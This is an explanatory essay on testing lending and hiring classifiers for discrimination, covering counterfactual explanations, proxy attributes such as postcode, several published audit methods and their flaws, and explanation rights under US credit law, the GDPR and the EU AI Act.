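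Another worry is that the test will nearly always flag some cases. If women earn less and a bank considers salary, some women just below the cutoff will have counterfactuals above it. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that this can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They answer that a flagged case is only preliminary evidence, which the bank can rebut by showing that it needs the salary information. They add that showing salary isn't neutral is useful even when the bank wins.

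### Which attribute carried the effect

A woman whose case is flagged learns that people like her did worse than the men she is compared with, but not whether her salary or her account balance led to her rejection. The copying test can show which one did, using the counterfactual in place of the accepted neighbour.

An applicant with the average record of the women's groups in the 233 loan cases has a salary of $86,332 and a balance of $24,734. Her score is about $210,000, well short of the $225,000 she needs. The men around the counterfactuals had an average salary of $96,898 and an average balance of $28,677.

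| Copied from the men | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86,332 | 24,734 | 210,003 | − |
| Salary | 96,898 | 24,734 | 220,569 | − |
| Balance | 86,332 | 28,677 | 229,718 | + |
| Both | 96,898 | 28,677 | 240,284 | + |

Changing the account balance alone reverses the decision and changing the salary alone doesn't, so the balance better explains what the classifier did. But in the causal model, a person's balance rises by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary. The salary gap of $10,566 therefore accounts for about $3,170 of the $3,943 gap in balances, or 80 percent. The woman would have needed to show the bank a larger balance, but her lower salary explains most of how being a woman lost her the loan.

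## Proxy attributes and reasons that look neutral

A bank that doesn't record its applicants' sex can still reject more women than men, and none of its explanations will mention sex. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell pointed out in 2017 that counterfactual explanations can reveal discrimination but can't rule it out. If changing only someone's race reverses the decision, the decision depended on race. But race may still have mattered when raising only their income reverses it, because an explanation doesn't have to include every factor that affected the decision.

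A counterfactual explanation can leave out an attribute that the model used. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, trained a linear model to predict from grades, LSAT scores and race whether law students would pass the bar exam. They then computed a counterfactual explanation for each of the 884 students predicted to fail. Only about 6 percent of the explanations changed the student's race to white. The others raised grades and LSAT scores instead. But race affected the model's score for all 884 students, because a linear model gives race the same weight for everyone.

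A sufficient reason, which guarantees the decision, is better evidence. If it leaves out gender, changing gender alone can't reverse the decision. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, show why even this doesn't rule out discrimination. In their example from German credit data, a classifier rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The sufficient reason he receives includes being single and wanting the loan for a car, but not his gender. However, no woman in the data was both single and borrowing for a car, so in practice the reason applies only to men. This pattern comes from 1,000 records and may not hold for future applicants, since it would no longer hold if even one woman who was single applied for a car loan.

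### A rejection explained by postcode

Suppose a lender serves two districts, North and South. It rejects Amara, a Black applicant from the North, and explains that it would have given her the loan if she lived in the South. The explanation is true. Forty applicants, including Amara, have the same income, savings and debts. The table shows how many of them the lender would accept under two possible classifiers, one that rejects Black applicants and one that rejects applicants from the North.

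| Applicants | Number | Accepted if the classifier rejects Black people | Accepted if it rejects the North |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, North | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Black, North | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| White, South | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Black, South | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate, white | 20 | 100% | 75% |
| Acceptance rate, Black | 20 | 0% | 25% |

Amara's lender uses the second classifier, so changing her ethnicity wouldn't help her. If the distance used to choose her neighbours includes postcode, they all live in the North, the lender rejected all of them, and her treatment looks normal. If it leaves postcode out, her neighbours come from both districts, and the comparison shows a gap of about 50 points between white and Black applicants. It also shows that the lender accepted every neighbour in the South and rejected every one in the North. An investigator who suspects a proxy should therefore run the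 comparison both ways. A gap that disappears once the neighbours share a postcode probably comes from the postcode, while the first classifier's gap would remain.

If every Black applicant lived in the North and every white one in the South, the two classifiers would agree about every real person, but changing someone's ethnicity would reverse the decision under only one of them. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of classifiers exists whenever some attribute can reveal the protected one, and conclude that changing the protected attribute isn't an adequate test. They would also count a reason as discriminatory if all the real people it applies to belong to one group. That standard is too strict to cover Amara's case, because a quarter of the applicants from the North are white.

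People often fail to recognise a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), participants judged loan applicants with help from a biased classifier. Some profiles listed the applicant's gender, while others listed a university, which was sometimes a women's college. Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the profiles listed gender, but not when they listed a university. In both cases, explanations led participants to accept fewer women, perhaps by making the biased predictions easier to justify. In the university version, participants who had explanations accepted more women once the researchers told them that the classifier was biased. The lender's explanation would similarly be more useful to Amara if it came with the ethnic makeup of the two districts.

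### Three kinds of dependence

A classifier can use a protected attribute directly, a proxy that helps its predictions only by revealing the protected attribute, or an attribute that correlates with the group but also predicts the outcome in its own right. The lender's postcode attribute could be either of the last two, depending on the data. The next table gives two invented histories, with the percentage of past applicants labelled good risks in the training data.

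| Training data | Applicants | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan officers | White | 80 | 80 |
| | Black | 40 | 40 |
| | All | 50 | 70 |
| Floods in the North | White | 60 | 80 |
| | Black | 60 | 80 |
| | All | 60 | 80 |

In the first history, loan officers chose the labels and marked down Black applicants wherever they lived. In the second, floods made people in the North miss payments, whatever their ethnicity. A classifier trained on all applicants together, without their ethnicity, can learn to penalise the North in either history. The rule is the same in both cases, so querying the classifier or comparing Amara with her neighbours can't reveal which history produced it. To find out, an investigator must check whether postcode still predicts the label among people of the same ethnicity, which requires the training data with ethnicity attached.

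*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses a definition by Prince and Schwarcz that draws roughly this line. Under their definition, using an attribute is proxy discrimination only if the attribute gets its predictive power from its link with the protected one. For example, part-time work might predict fewer car insurance claims because more women than men work part-time and women tend to drive more safely. An employer might also judge applicants by their vocabulary, which reflects their education. If education also makes people less religious, this will disadvantage religious applicants, but it isn't proxy discrimination under the definition, because vocabulary predicts ability through its link with education, not religion.

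The insurance example shows that a proxy of the second kind can make predictions more accurate, so accuracy doesn't prove that using an attribute is innocent. The classification also depends on what else the insurer knows. If the insurer could measure careful driving directly, part-time work would no longer improve its predictions.

Weerts and colleagues also distinguish how well an attribute reveals the protected one (*proxy capacity*) from how far the classifier's output depends on it (*proxy use*). A photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a program that analyses photographs doesn't necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

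*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test of capacity for lenders. The test finds the value, or range of values, of an attribute at which the protected group is most concentrated, and compares the odds of belonging to the group there with the odds overall. In Amara's case, the odds that an applicant is Black are 3 to 1 in the North and 1 to 1 overall, so postcode multiplies the odds by 3. Looking for the most revealing value catches attributes that reveal group membership for only a few people, which an average correlation can miss. A ratio of odds also treats rare groups more evenly than a fixed percentage does. If the test instead required a group to make up 95 percent of the people with some value, the attribute would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that is half the population, but by about 614 for a group that is 3 percent of it.

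Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, lets the lender decide how large a ratio is acceptable. The lender could be guided by the ratios for attributes already accepted, such as credit scores, which also differ between groups. This approach is practical, but it makes what lenders already do the standard. The test also checks only one attribute at a time. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that combinations of attributes, such as the pages in someone's browsing history, can also reveal gender.

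### Comparing the reasons that each group receives

A proxy may be easier to spot in many people's explanations than in one. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, compare which attributes could reverse rejections in each group. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the classifier without the protected attribute.
2. For each rejected person, change one attribute at a time and note which changes reverse the decision. For a number, try the values that divide the data into tenths. For a category, try up to ten common values.
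3. For each attribute, calculate the share of rejected people in each group whose decision it can reverse.
4. Subtract the unprotected group's share from the protected group's. The attribute with the largest difference is the main suspect.

In their example, a classifier fails pupils who attend School 2 or have a low IQ score. It fails four girls, all with high scores at School 2, so changing the school would reverse all four decisions. It also fails three boys, one because of his school, one because of his score and one because of both. Changing the school alone would reverse only the first boy's decision, so the difference for school is 4/4 − 1/3 = 2/3. Pupils' hobbies are the attribute most closely related to gender in these data, but their difference is zero because the classifier doesn't use them. Giving zero to unused attributes is the method's main advantage over a test of capacity.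 The method also tries every attribute, so the classifier's owner can't hide a proxy by choosing which explanations to release.

Goethals and colleagues applied the method to random forests trained on five datasets. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions as the researchers removed attributes.

| Data | Groups | Main suspect | All attributes | Without protected attribute | Also without suspect |
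|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men and women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia | Locals and foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Crime in US communities | Non-Black and Black | Births to unmarried parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| School pupils | Boys and girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law students | White and non-white | LSAT score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

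The Catalan figure of 11.9 is doubtful, because the two rates printed beside it, 81.2 and 75.2 percent, differ by only 6.0 points.

The school data show that removing a protected attribute can hurt the group the removal was meant to protect. Girls got better marks than boys at both schools, but more of them went to the school with lower marks. When the classifier used gender, it gave girls some credit for their gender. Three boys would have got a better prediction if they had been girls, and no girl would have got a better one as a boy. Without gender, the classifier could no longer offset the penalty for the school, and the gap grew from 4.3 points to 11.5.

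On Adult, removing marital status changed little, probably because another column still listed people as husbands or wives. As an alternative to removal, Sharma suggests altering a proxy so that it reveals less. For example, a lender could cap the length of credit history so that very long histories no longer reveal an applicant's age but shorter ones still count.

The method looks only at rejected people, so it misses a proxy that explains every rejection. This is a serious flaw, and Goethals and colleagues don't discuss it. Amara's lender rejects everyone in the North and nobody else, so moving south would help 100% of rejected Black applicants and 100% of rejected white ones. Postcode therefore gets a difference of 0, although it causes the whole gap between the groups. Dividing by everyone in each group, instead of only those rejected, would fix this case. Postcode keeps 75% of Black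 applicants (15 of 20) and 25% of white applicants (5 of 20) from getting a loan, a difference of 50 points.

Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that changing one attribute at a time is a problem when one group is further from the classifier's cutoff. In the COMPAS data, every attribute appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who were not African-American, because African-American defendants with unfavourable predictions more often needed several changes at once. A heavily disadvantaged group can therefore have fewer explanations to compare.

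The method also doesn't distinguish a proxy from a legitimate predictor. Goethals and colleagues leave that judgment to policymakers, who would have to decide, for instance, whether LSAT scores are a fair measure of ability or are themselves biased.

### Guessing which group an accepted record belongs to

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) test whether a rejected woman would need a record more typical of a man to be accepted. They train one classifier to make the decisions without the protected attribute and a second to guess that attribute from the rest of the record. For each rejected person, they produce 100 counterfactual records that the first classifier accepts. The person's *counterfactual flips* score is the share of those records that the second classifier assigns to the other group.

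Suppose a bank rejects Anna, and the accepted versions of her record have a longer employment contract and a higher income. If the second classifier classifies Anna's real record as a woman's and 80 of the 100 accepted versions as men's, her score is 80 percent. Cornacchia and colleagues treat a classifier as biased if the average score differs between rejected women and rejected men.

On Adult, with artificial records, the average was 67 to 74 points higher for women under all seven ordinary classifiers tested. With accepted records from real people in the data, the difference was 76 to 79 points. Removing age, race and every attribute strongly correlated with a protected one widened the range with artificial records, from 18 points for one classifier to 92 for another.

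These numbers don't show that gender affected the decisions. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone who works at least 40 hours a week. Men in the data work longer hours, so the second classifier predicts "male" from 40 hours upwards. Every rejected woman then scores 100 percent and every rejected man scores zero, whether or not the job requires 40 hours. The score shows that accepted records look more like men's, which is also true when the classifier uses a legitimate predictor that differs between the sexes.

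The difference in flips can also contradict other measures. On the reduced Adult data, a neural network had the smallest gap in acceptance between high-earning men and high-earning women of the ten classifiers tested, at under two percentage points, and the largest difference in flips, at 92 points. Cornacchia and colleagues say that the two measures complement each other, but the flips alone don't show whether the network has a hidden bias or has learned that long hours and certain occupations go with high pay.

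The result also depends on how the counterfactual records are made. For one classifier designed to reduce bias, the difference on the full Adult data was 8 points with artificial records and 54 with real ones. An auditor who used only artificial records would probably have approved the classifier.

### Auditing hiring decisions one at a time

In August 2026, an independent researcher proposed a simpler check for hiring software in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026). The audit separates a candidate's "merit" features from protected attributes and their close proxies. It changes the protected attributes and proxies to those of a privileged candidate, leaves the merit features unchanged and runs the software again to get a new score. The difference between the two scores measures the bias, and the audit flags the decision if the new score reverses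 it.

Barach chose a privileged baseline over an average one, which affects which rejections the audit flags. Suppose the software subtracts 15 points from each woman's score, a third of candidates are women and the cutoff is 50. A woman who scores 38 would score 53 as a man, so the audit flags her rejection. An average baseline would remove only two thirds of the penalty, or 10 points. She would still be rejected with a score of 48, so the audit would not flag her rejection.

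Barach argues for the privileged baseline because an average one could make a decision that used no protected information look biased, only because the candidate differs from the average. This is wrong, at least for the linear formula in the paper. The formula multiplies each difference from the baseline by the software's weight for that attribute, so if the weight is zero, the result is zero under any baseline. A better argument is that the privileged baseline shows whether a rejected woman would have got through as a man, which is what she wants to know. It also avoids scoring an averaged candidate who is one-third female.

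However, this baseline hides favouritism. A man who scores 52 with no penalty keeps that score, so the audit doesn't show that he passed only because he is a man. Under the average baseline, his score would drop to 47 and the audit would flag him. An employer that wants to find both penalties and favouritism should switch each candidate's sex.

Barach's results on Adult don't fit the stated baseline. Men's scores should hardly ever exceed their scores as privileged candidates, yet the average man gained 7.5 points. The audit flagged 8.0 percent of decisions, but only 0.9 percent were rejections that should have gone the other way, so most flagged decisions favored the person. Either the experiment used another baseline, or it chose the wrong privileged group for one attribute. Age is a likely candidate, because Barach treats people over forty as disadvantaged, while older people in Adult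 tend to have higher incomes. On COMPAS, where race was the only protected attribute, the average gain for white defendants was exactly zero, as expected.

The main results also show very little, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that the audit's own change reverses. Barach reports that the size of the score change identifies these decisions well, but the audit has already found all of them by checking whether the decision reverses. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest score changes finds 55 percent of the wrongly rejected candidates, whereas reviewing the flagged rejections, which are 0.9 percent of all decisions, would find all of them.

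The software in these experiments received sex and race directly. If it had used only education and working hours, the audit would have found nothing, because Barach classes both as merit. Correcting every flagged decision on Adult raised women's rate of advancement from 8 percent of men's to only 45 percent. Barach attributes the remaining gap to proxy information in the merit features. It could also reflect real differences in qualifications, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations because someone has to decide what counts as merit before it starts.

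### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Most of these checks require knowing who belongs to the protected group, which auditors often don't know. According to Sharma, lenders usually have to estimate group membership. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each ethnic group.

The errors can be large enough to mislead an investigation. If an auditor of Amara's lender has only postcodes, and counts everyone in the North as Black and everyone in the South as white, the auditor will misclassify one applicant in four.

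| Classifier | True gap in acceptance | Gap the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects Black people | 100 points | 50 points |
| Rejects the North | 50 points | 100 points |

The auditor estimates the direct discrimination at half its true size and the effect of the postcode rule at twice its true size, so it ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. It overestimates the postcode rule's effect because it guesses ethnicity from postcode, which the classifier also uses. Adding surnames would reduce both errors but not remove them.

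Sharma describes a related problem in testing for proxies. Suppose 20 percent of applicants belong to a group, but 80 percent of those with a certain occupation do. If the estimated probability of membership averages 0.6 for members and 0.1 for everyone else, the group's apparent share of that occupation is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 percent, and the proxy looks much weaker than it is. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to the level a true proxy would be expected to reach. To do this, the lender must know how accurate the estimates are, which requires some people whose ethnicity it already knows.

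Overall accuracy can also be misleading. The second classifier of Cornacchia and colleagues predicted sex correctly for about 85 percent of people in the Adult dataset. In the German credit data its accuracy was 69 percent, the same as predicting that everyone is a man. Comparisons with a few neighbours are especially unreliable, because even at 85 percent accuracy the chance of predicting the sex of five neighbours all correctly is only 44 percent, if the errors are independent.

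Guessing people's ethnicity also creates a privacy risk. It produces a record of the ethnicity of people who may have chosen not to disclose it, and anyone with access to the guesses could use them to discriminate. Barach recommends using protected attributes only for the audit and never in the scoring. This limits one kind of misuse, but it doesn't prevent leaks or help someone whose file now contains a wrong guess.

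A person who complains can state their own ethnicity, so the investigator lacks only the neighbours'. The lender could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer their ethnicity and check its estimates against the answers, though people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse.

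## When a difference counts as a reason in law

Amara doesn't have to prove discrimination to find out why the lender rejected her. Both the United States and the European Union give many rejected applicants a right to an explanation. A lender could find the reasons it must give by comparing the applicant with similar people, although neither jurisdiction requires this method.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

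The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. Regulation B defines discrimination by comparison, as treating someone "less favorably than other applicants" (quoted by Lexaris), but a statement of reasons needn't mention any other applicant. Telling someone that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough either, according to the text quoted in *reg b adverse action* on the BankersOnline website.

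The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the November 2025 version, a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered and include all the principal ones. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short".

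The accuracy requirement rules out some reasons that a comparison with neighbours can produce. In the invented master's-degree case, Waller and colleagues' method gave race as the reason for a rejection, although the classifier used only education. A lender that gave that reason would break the rule. Amara's lender would have to cite her postcode, even if she couldn't see what it had to do with repaying a loan, but it wouldn't have to tell her that most applicants from the North are Black.

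The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If someone passes automated scoring and a loan officer then turns them down, the lender must give the officer's reasons. Comparing that person with similar applicants whom the scoring program rejected would explain the program's decisions rather than the officer's.

### Three comparisons and three different reasons

The commentary describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons for a denial. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants.

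Suppose a lender gives points for income, time in the current job and credit history, and requires a total of 60. An applicant has 55. The next table compares the applicant with both of those averages and with the average of the three accepted applicants most similar to them. The figures in brackets show how far each average is above or below the applicant's points.

| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | All applicants | Three nearest accepted |
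|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 (+2) | 32 (+12) | 20 (0) |
| Time in job | 10 | 18 (+8) | 16 (+6) | 11 (+1) |
| Credit history | 25 | 22 (−3) | 24 (−1) | 30 (+5) |
| Total | 55 | 62 | 72 | 61 |

The main reason is time in the job under the first method, income under the second and credit history under the third. Five more points on any factor would have changed the decision, so the scoring rule gives no basis for ranking one reason above another. Which reason comes first depends only on the choice of comparison group.

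The comparison with neighbours identifies credit history because the neighbours share the applicant's weaknesses. They also have low incomes and short times in their jobs, so they could pass only by earning more points on other factors. Choosing similar people therefore tends to hide the applicant's biggest weaknesses. Here it identifies a factor on which the applicant is better than average. This is useful to someone who wants to know what would have been enough, but it is a strange account of why the lender rejected them.

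Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, similarly distinguish between comparing someone with an average, which reveals serious deficiencies, and giving a counterfactual explanation, which reveals near misses. An applicant told only about the near misses might never learn which factors hurt them most.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either average-based method. The neighbour method fails that test in this example. The lender could avoid the problem by listing all three factors, but a lender with dozens of factors would have to choose which to list.

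The average-based methods date from 1985 and need a separate number of points for each factor, which a random forest doesn't supply. A lender using such a classifier would first have to divide each prediction among the attributes with a tool such as SHAP, which introduces further choices. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders actually use the methods in the commentary.

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

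The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision was necessary for a contract or they consented to it, they can also give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* attributes this rule to an earlier judgment.

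In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what this information must convey. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her suggested that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the assessment used to refuse her.

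The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. But a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

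That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the copying test can supply. A list of accepted neighbours usually can't supply one unless a neighbour, like Ana, differs from the rejected person in only one attribute.

The judgment leaves open which counterfactual explanation a company should choose when several are true. However, the company must make clear which data it used, and this limits what it can hide.

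The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were not yet law in December 2026. According to usd AG's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the parts of the Commission's package still under negotiation is expected in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Many lenders use a program's output but leave the final decision to an employee, so the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is useful mainly in those cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where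 EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, delayed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, according to National Law Review. In *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the proposal that became this regulation, European Commission officials explained that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so Article 86 binds no one before then.

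Some applicants may have to wait even longer. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the new date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a private bank could keep using an unchanged scoring program from 2026 and owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, whether or not they change their systems.

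Nobody has yet tested in court how detailed these explanations must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, naming the "main elements" without saying how they affected the result would probably not be enough.

The 2026 regulation may also help auditors who don't know which groups people belong to. It allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The new provision doesn't require anyone to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out.

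### What a short list of attributes assumes

Barocas and colleagues criticise principal reasons and counterfactual explanations together because both highlight a few attributes and omit the rest. They argue that these explanations are less useful than they seem because people can't always change one attribute without affecting another, may be unable to make the change, and may disagree with the lender about which change is smallest.

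Ines, an invented applicant, earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years. Her lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and six for each year in the current job, and requires 64 points for a loan. Ines has 58, and the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of $46,000.

| What Ines does | Income | Years in job | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | 3 | 58 | − |
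| Moves to a better-paid job | $48,000 | 0 | 48 | − |
| Stays six months and gets a raise | $43,000 | 3.5 | 64 | + |

If Ines follows the advice by changing jobs, she ends up further from the loan, even though she now earns more than the lender said she needed. If she stays in her current job, half the suggested increase is enough. The explanation treated income as independent of time in the job and included no warning against losing that time. The lender could add a list of attributes to keep unchanged, but with many attributes the explanation would become long.

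Whether a change is feasible depends on the person. Someone caring for a relative may be unable to work longer hours, and someone who needs better health insurance may have a good reason to change jobs despite the effect on a loan application. A lender could give better advice if it knew about people's health, families and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

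The lender must also decide which change is smallest. Ines needs either $6,000 more in income or one more year in her job. If the lender counts $5,000 as equal to a year, the extra income equals 1.2 years, so the lender gives time in the job as the reason. If it counts $10,000 as equal to a year, the extra income equals only 0.6 years, so income becomes the reason. The scoring rule is the same in both cases. Lenders usually base this conversion on the spread of values in their data, which has little to do with how hard it is for Ines to earn more.

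Even the direction of a change can be unclear. A classifier might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so "length of employment" as a reason could mean that the person's time in the job was too short or too long. The result may also not be a yes or no. Someone who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate may still not know how to get one at a low rate. The lender could choose to explain how to get the loan that would earn it the most.

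Most of these objections, like Ferrario and Loi's, count against using the explanations as advice, not as evidence of what the decision depended on. For an investigator, a more important point from Barocas and colleagues is that a method looking for the easiest changes will tend to pass over attributes nobody can change, such as race, and may leave people believing that the outcome was under their control. One short list can't serve well as both advice and a check for discrimination, because the check must include attributes a person can't change and advice should leave them out.

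Giving people many explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would reduce the lender's power to choose. But enough answers would reveal the whole classifier, and Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist that. Regulators could solve part of this problem, because the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need from a company. They could check the full classifier while applicants receive a short explanation.

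### Showing one applicant another's record

Explanations based on real neighbours create a privacy problem for the people shown. If a bank shows a rejected applicant the age, working hours, education and employer of Ana, a similar customer, the applicant may recognise her and learn that she got a loan. Removing her name may not help much, because two similar customers are more likely than two random ones to live near each other or work at the same place. Someone who submitted many slightly different applications could also collect many people's records.

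In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation. This would have given her something like a reference pool. The CJEU didn't decide whether she should get the list, but it held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data must give the data to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant can see. A country can't decide this in advance with a general rule that trade secrets come first, as Austria had tried to do.

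Banks could also avoid showing real records, most simply by reporting only the change that would have reversed the decision. "You would have got the loan at 36" gives the applicant the same information they can get from Ana's case, without mentioning her. The bank can check this by querying its own classifier.

The bank could report averages or counts for similar people, such as "all five of the similar people we accepted had a degree". Small groups still leak information, because anyone who knows that Ana is one of the five can tell that she has a degree. Averages can also reveal one person's data. If the five nearest people earn $42,000 on average and the nearest four earn $40,000, the fifth earns 5 × 42,000 − 4 × 40,000 = $50,000. Larger groups are safer, but they include people who are less similar to the applicant. The averages in the CFPB's commentary usually cover many people and so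 reveal little about any one of them, which is an advantage over a comparison with five neighbours.

**Synthetic neighbours.** The bank could invent a person who resembles the applicant and whom the classifier accepts. This can protect real people's privacy, but not if the invented record nearly copies someone's data, as can happen when a program builds it from real records. A synthetic neighbour can show what a deterministic classifier would do, but not how the bank treated actual customers. It is therefore weak evidence if a loan officer made the decision or if the complaint is about a pattern of past rejections.

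In both cases, the bank chooses what to show, and the applicant can't check it against the original records. The risk is real, since CK received an explanation that contradicted the actual result. A court or regulator with access to the real neighbours' records could check that a summary is accurate, or that the classifier accepts the synthetic person, without showing anyone's record to the applicant.
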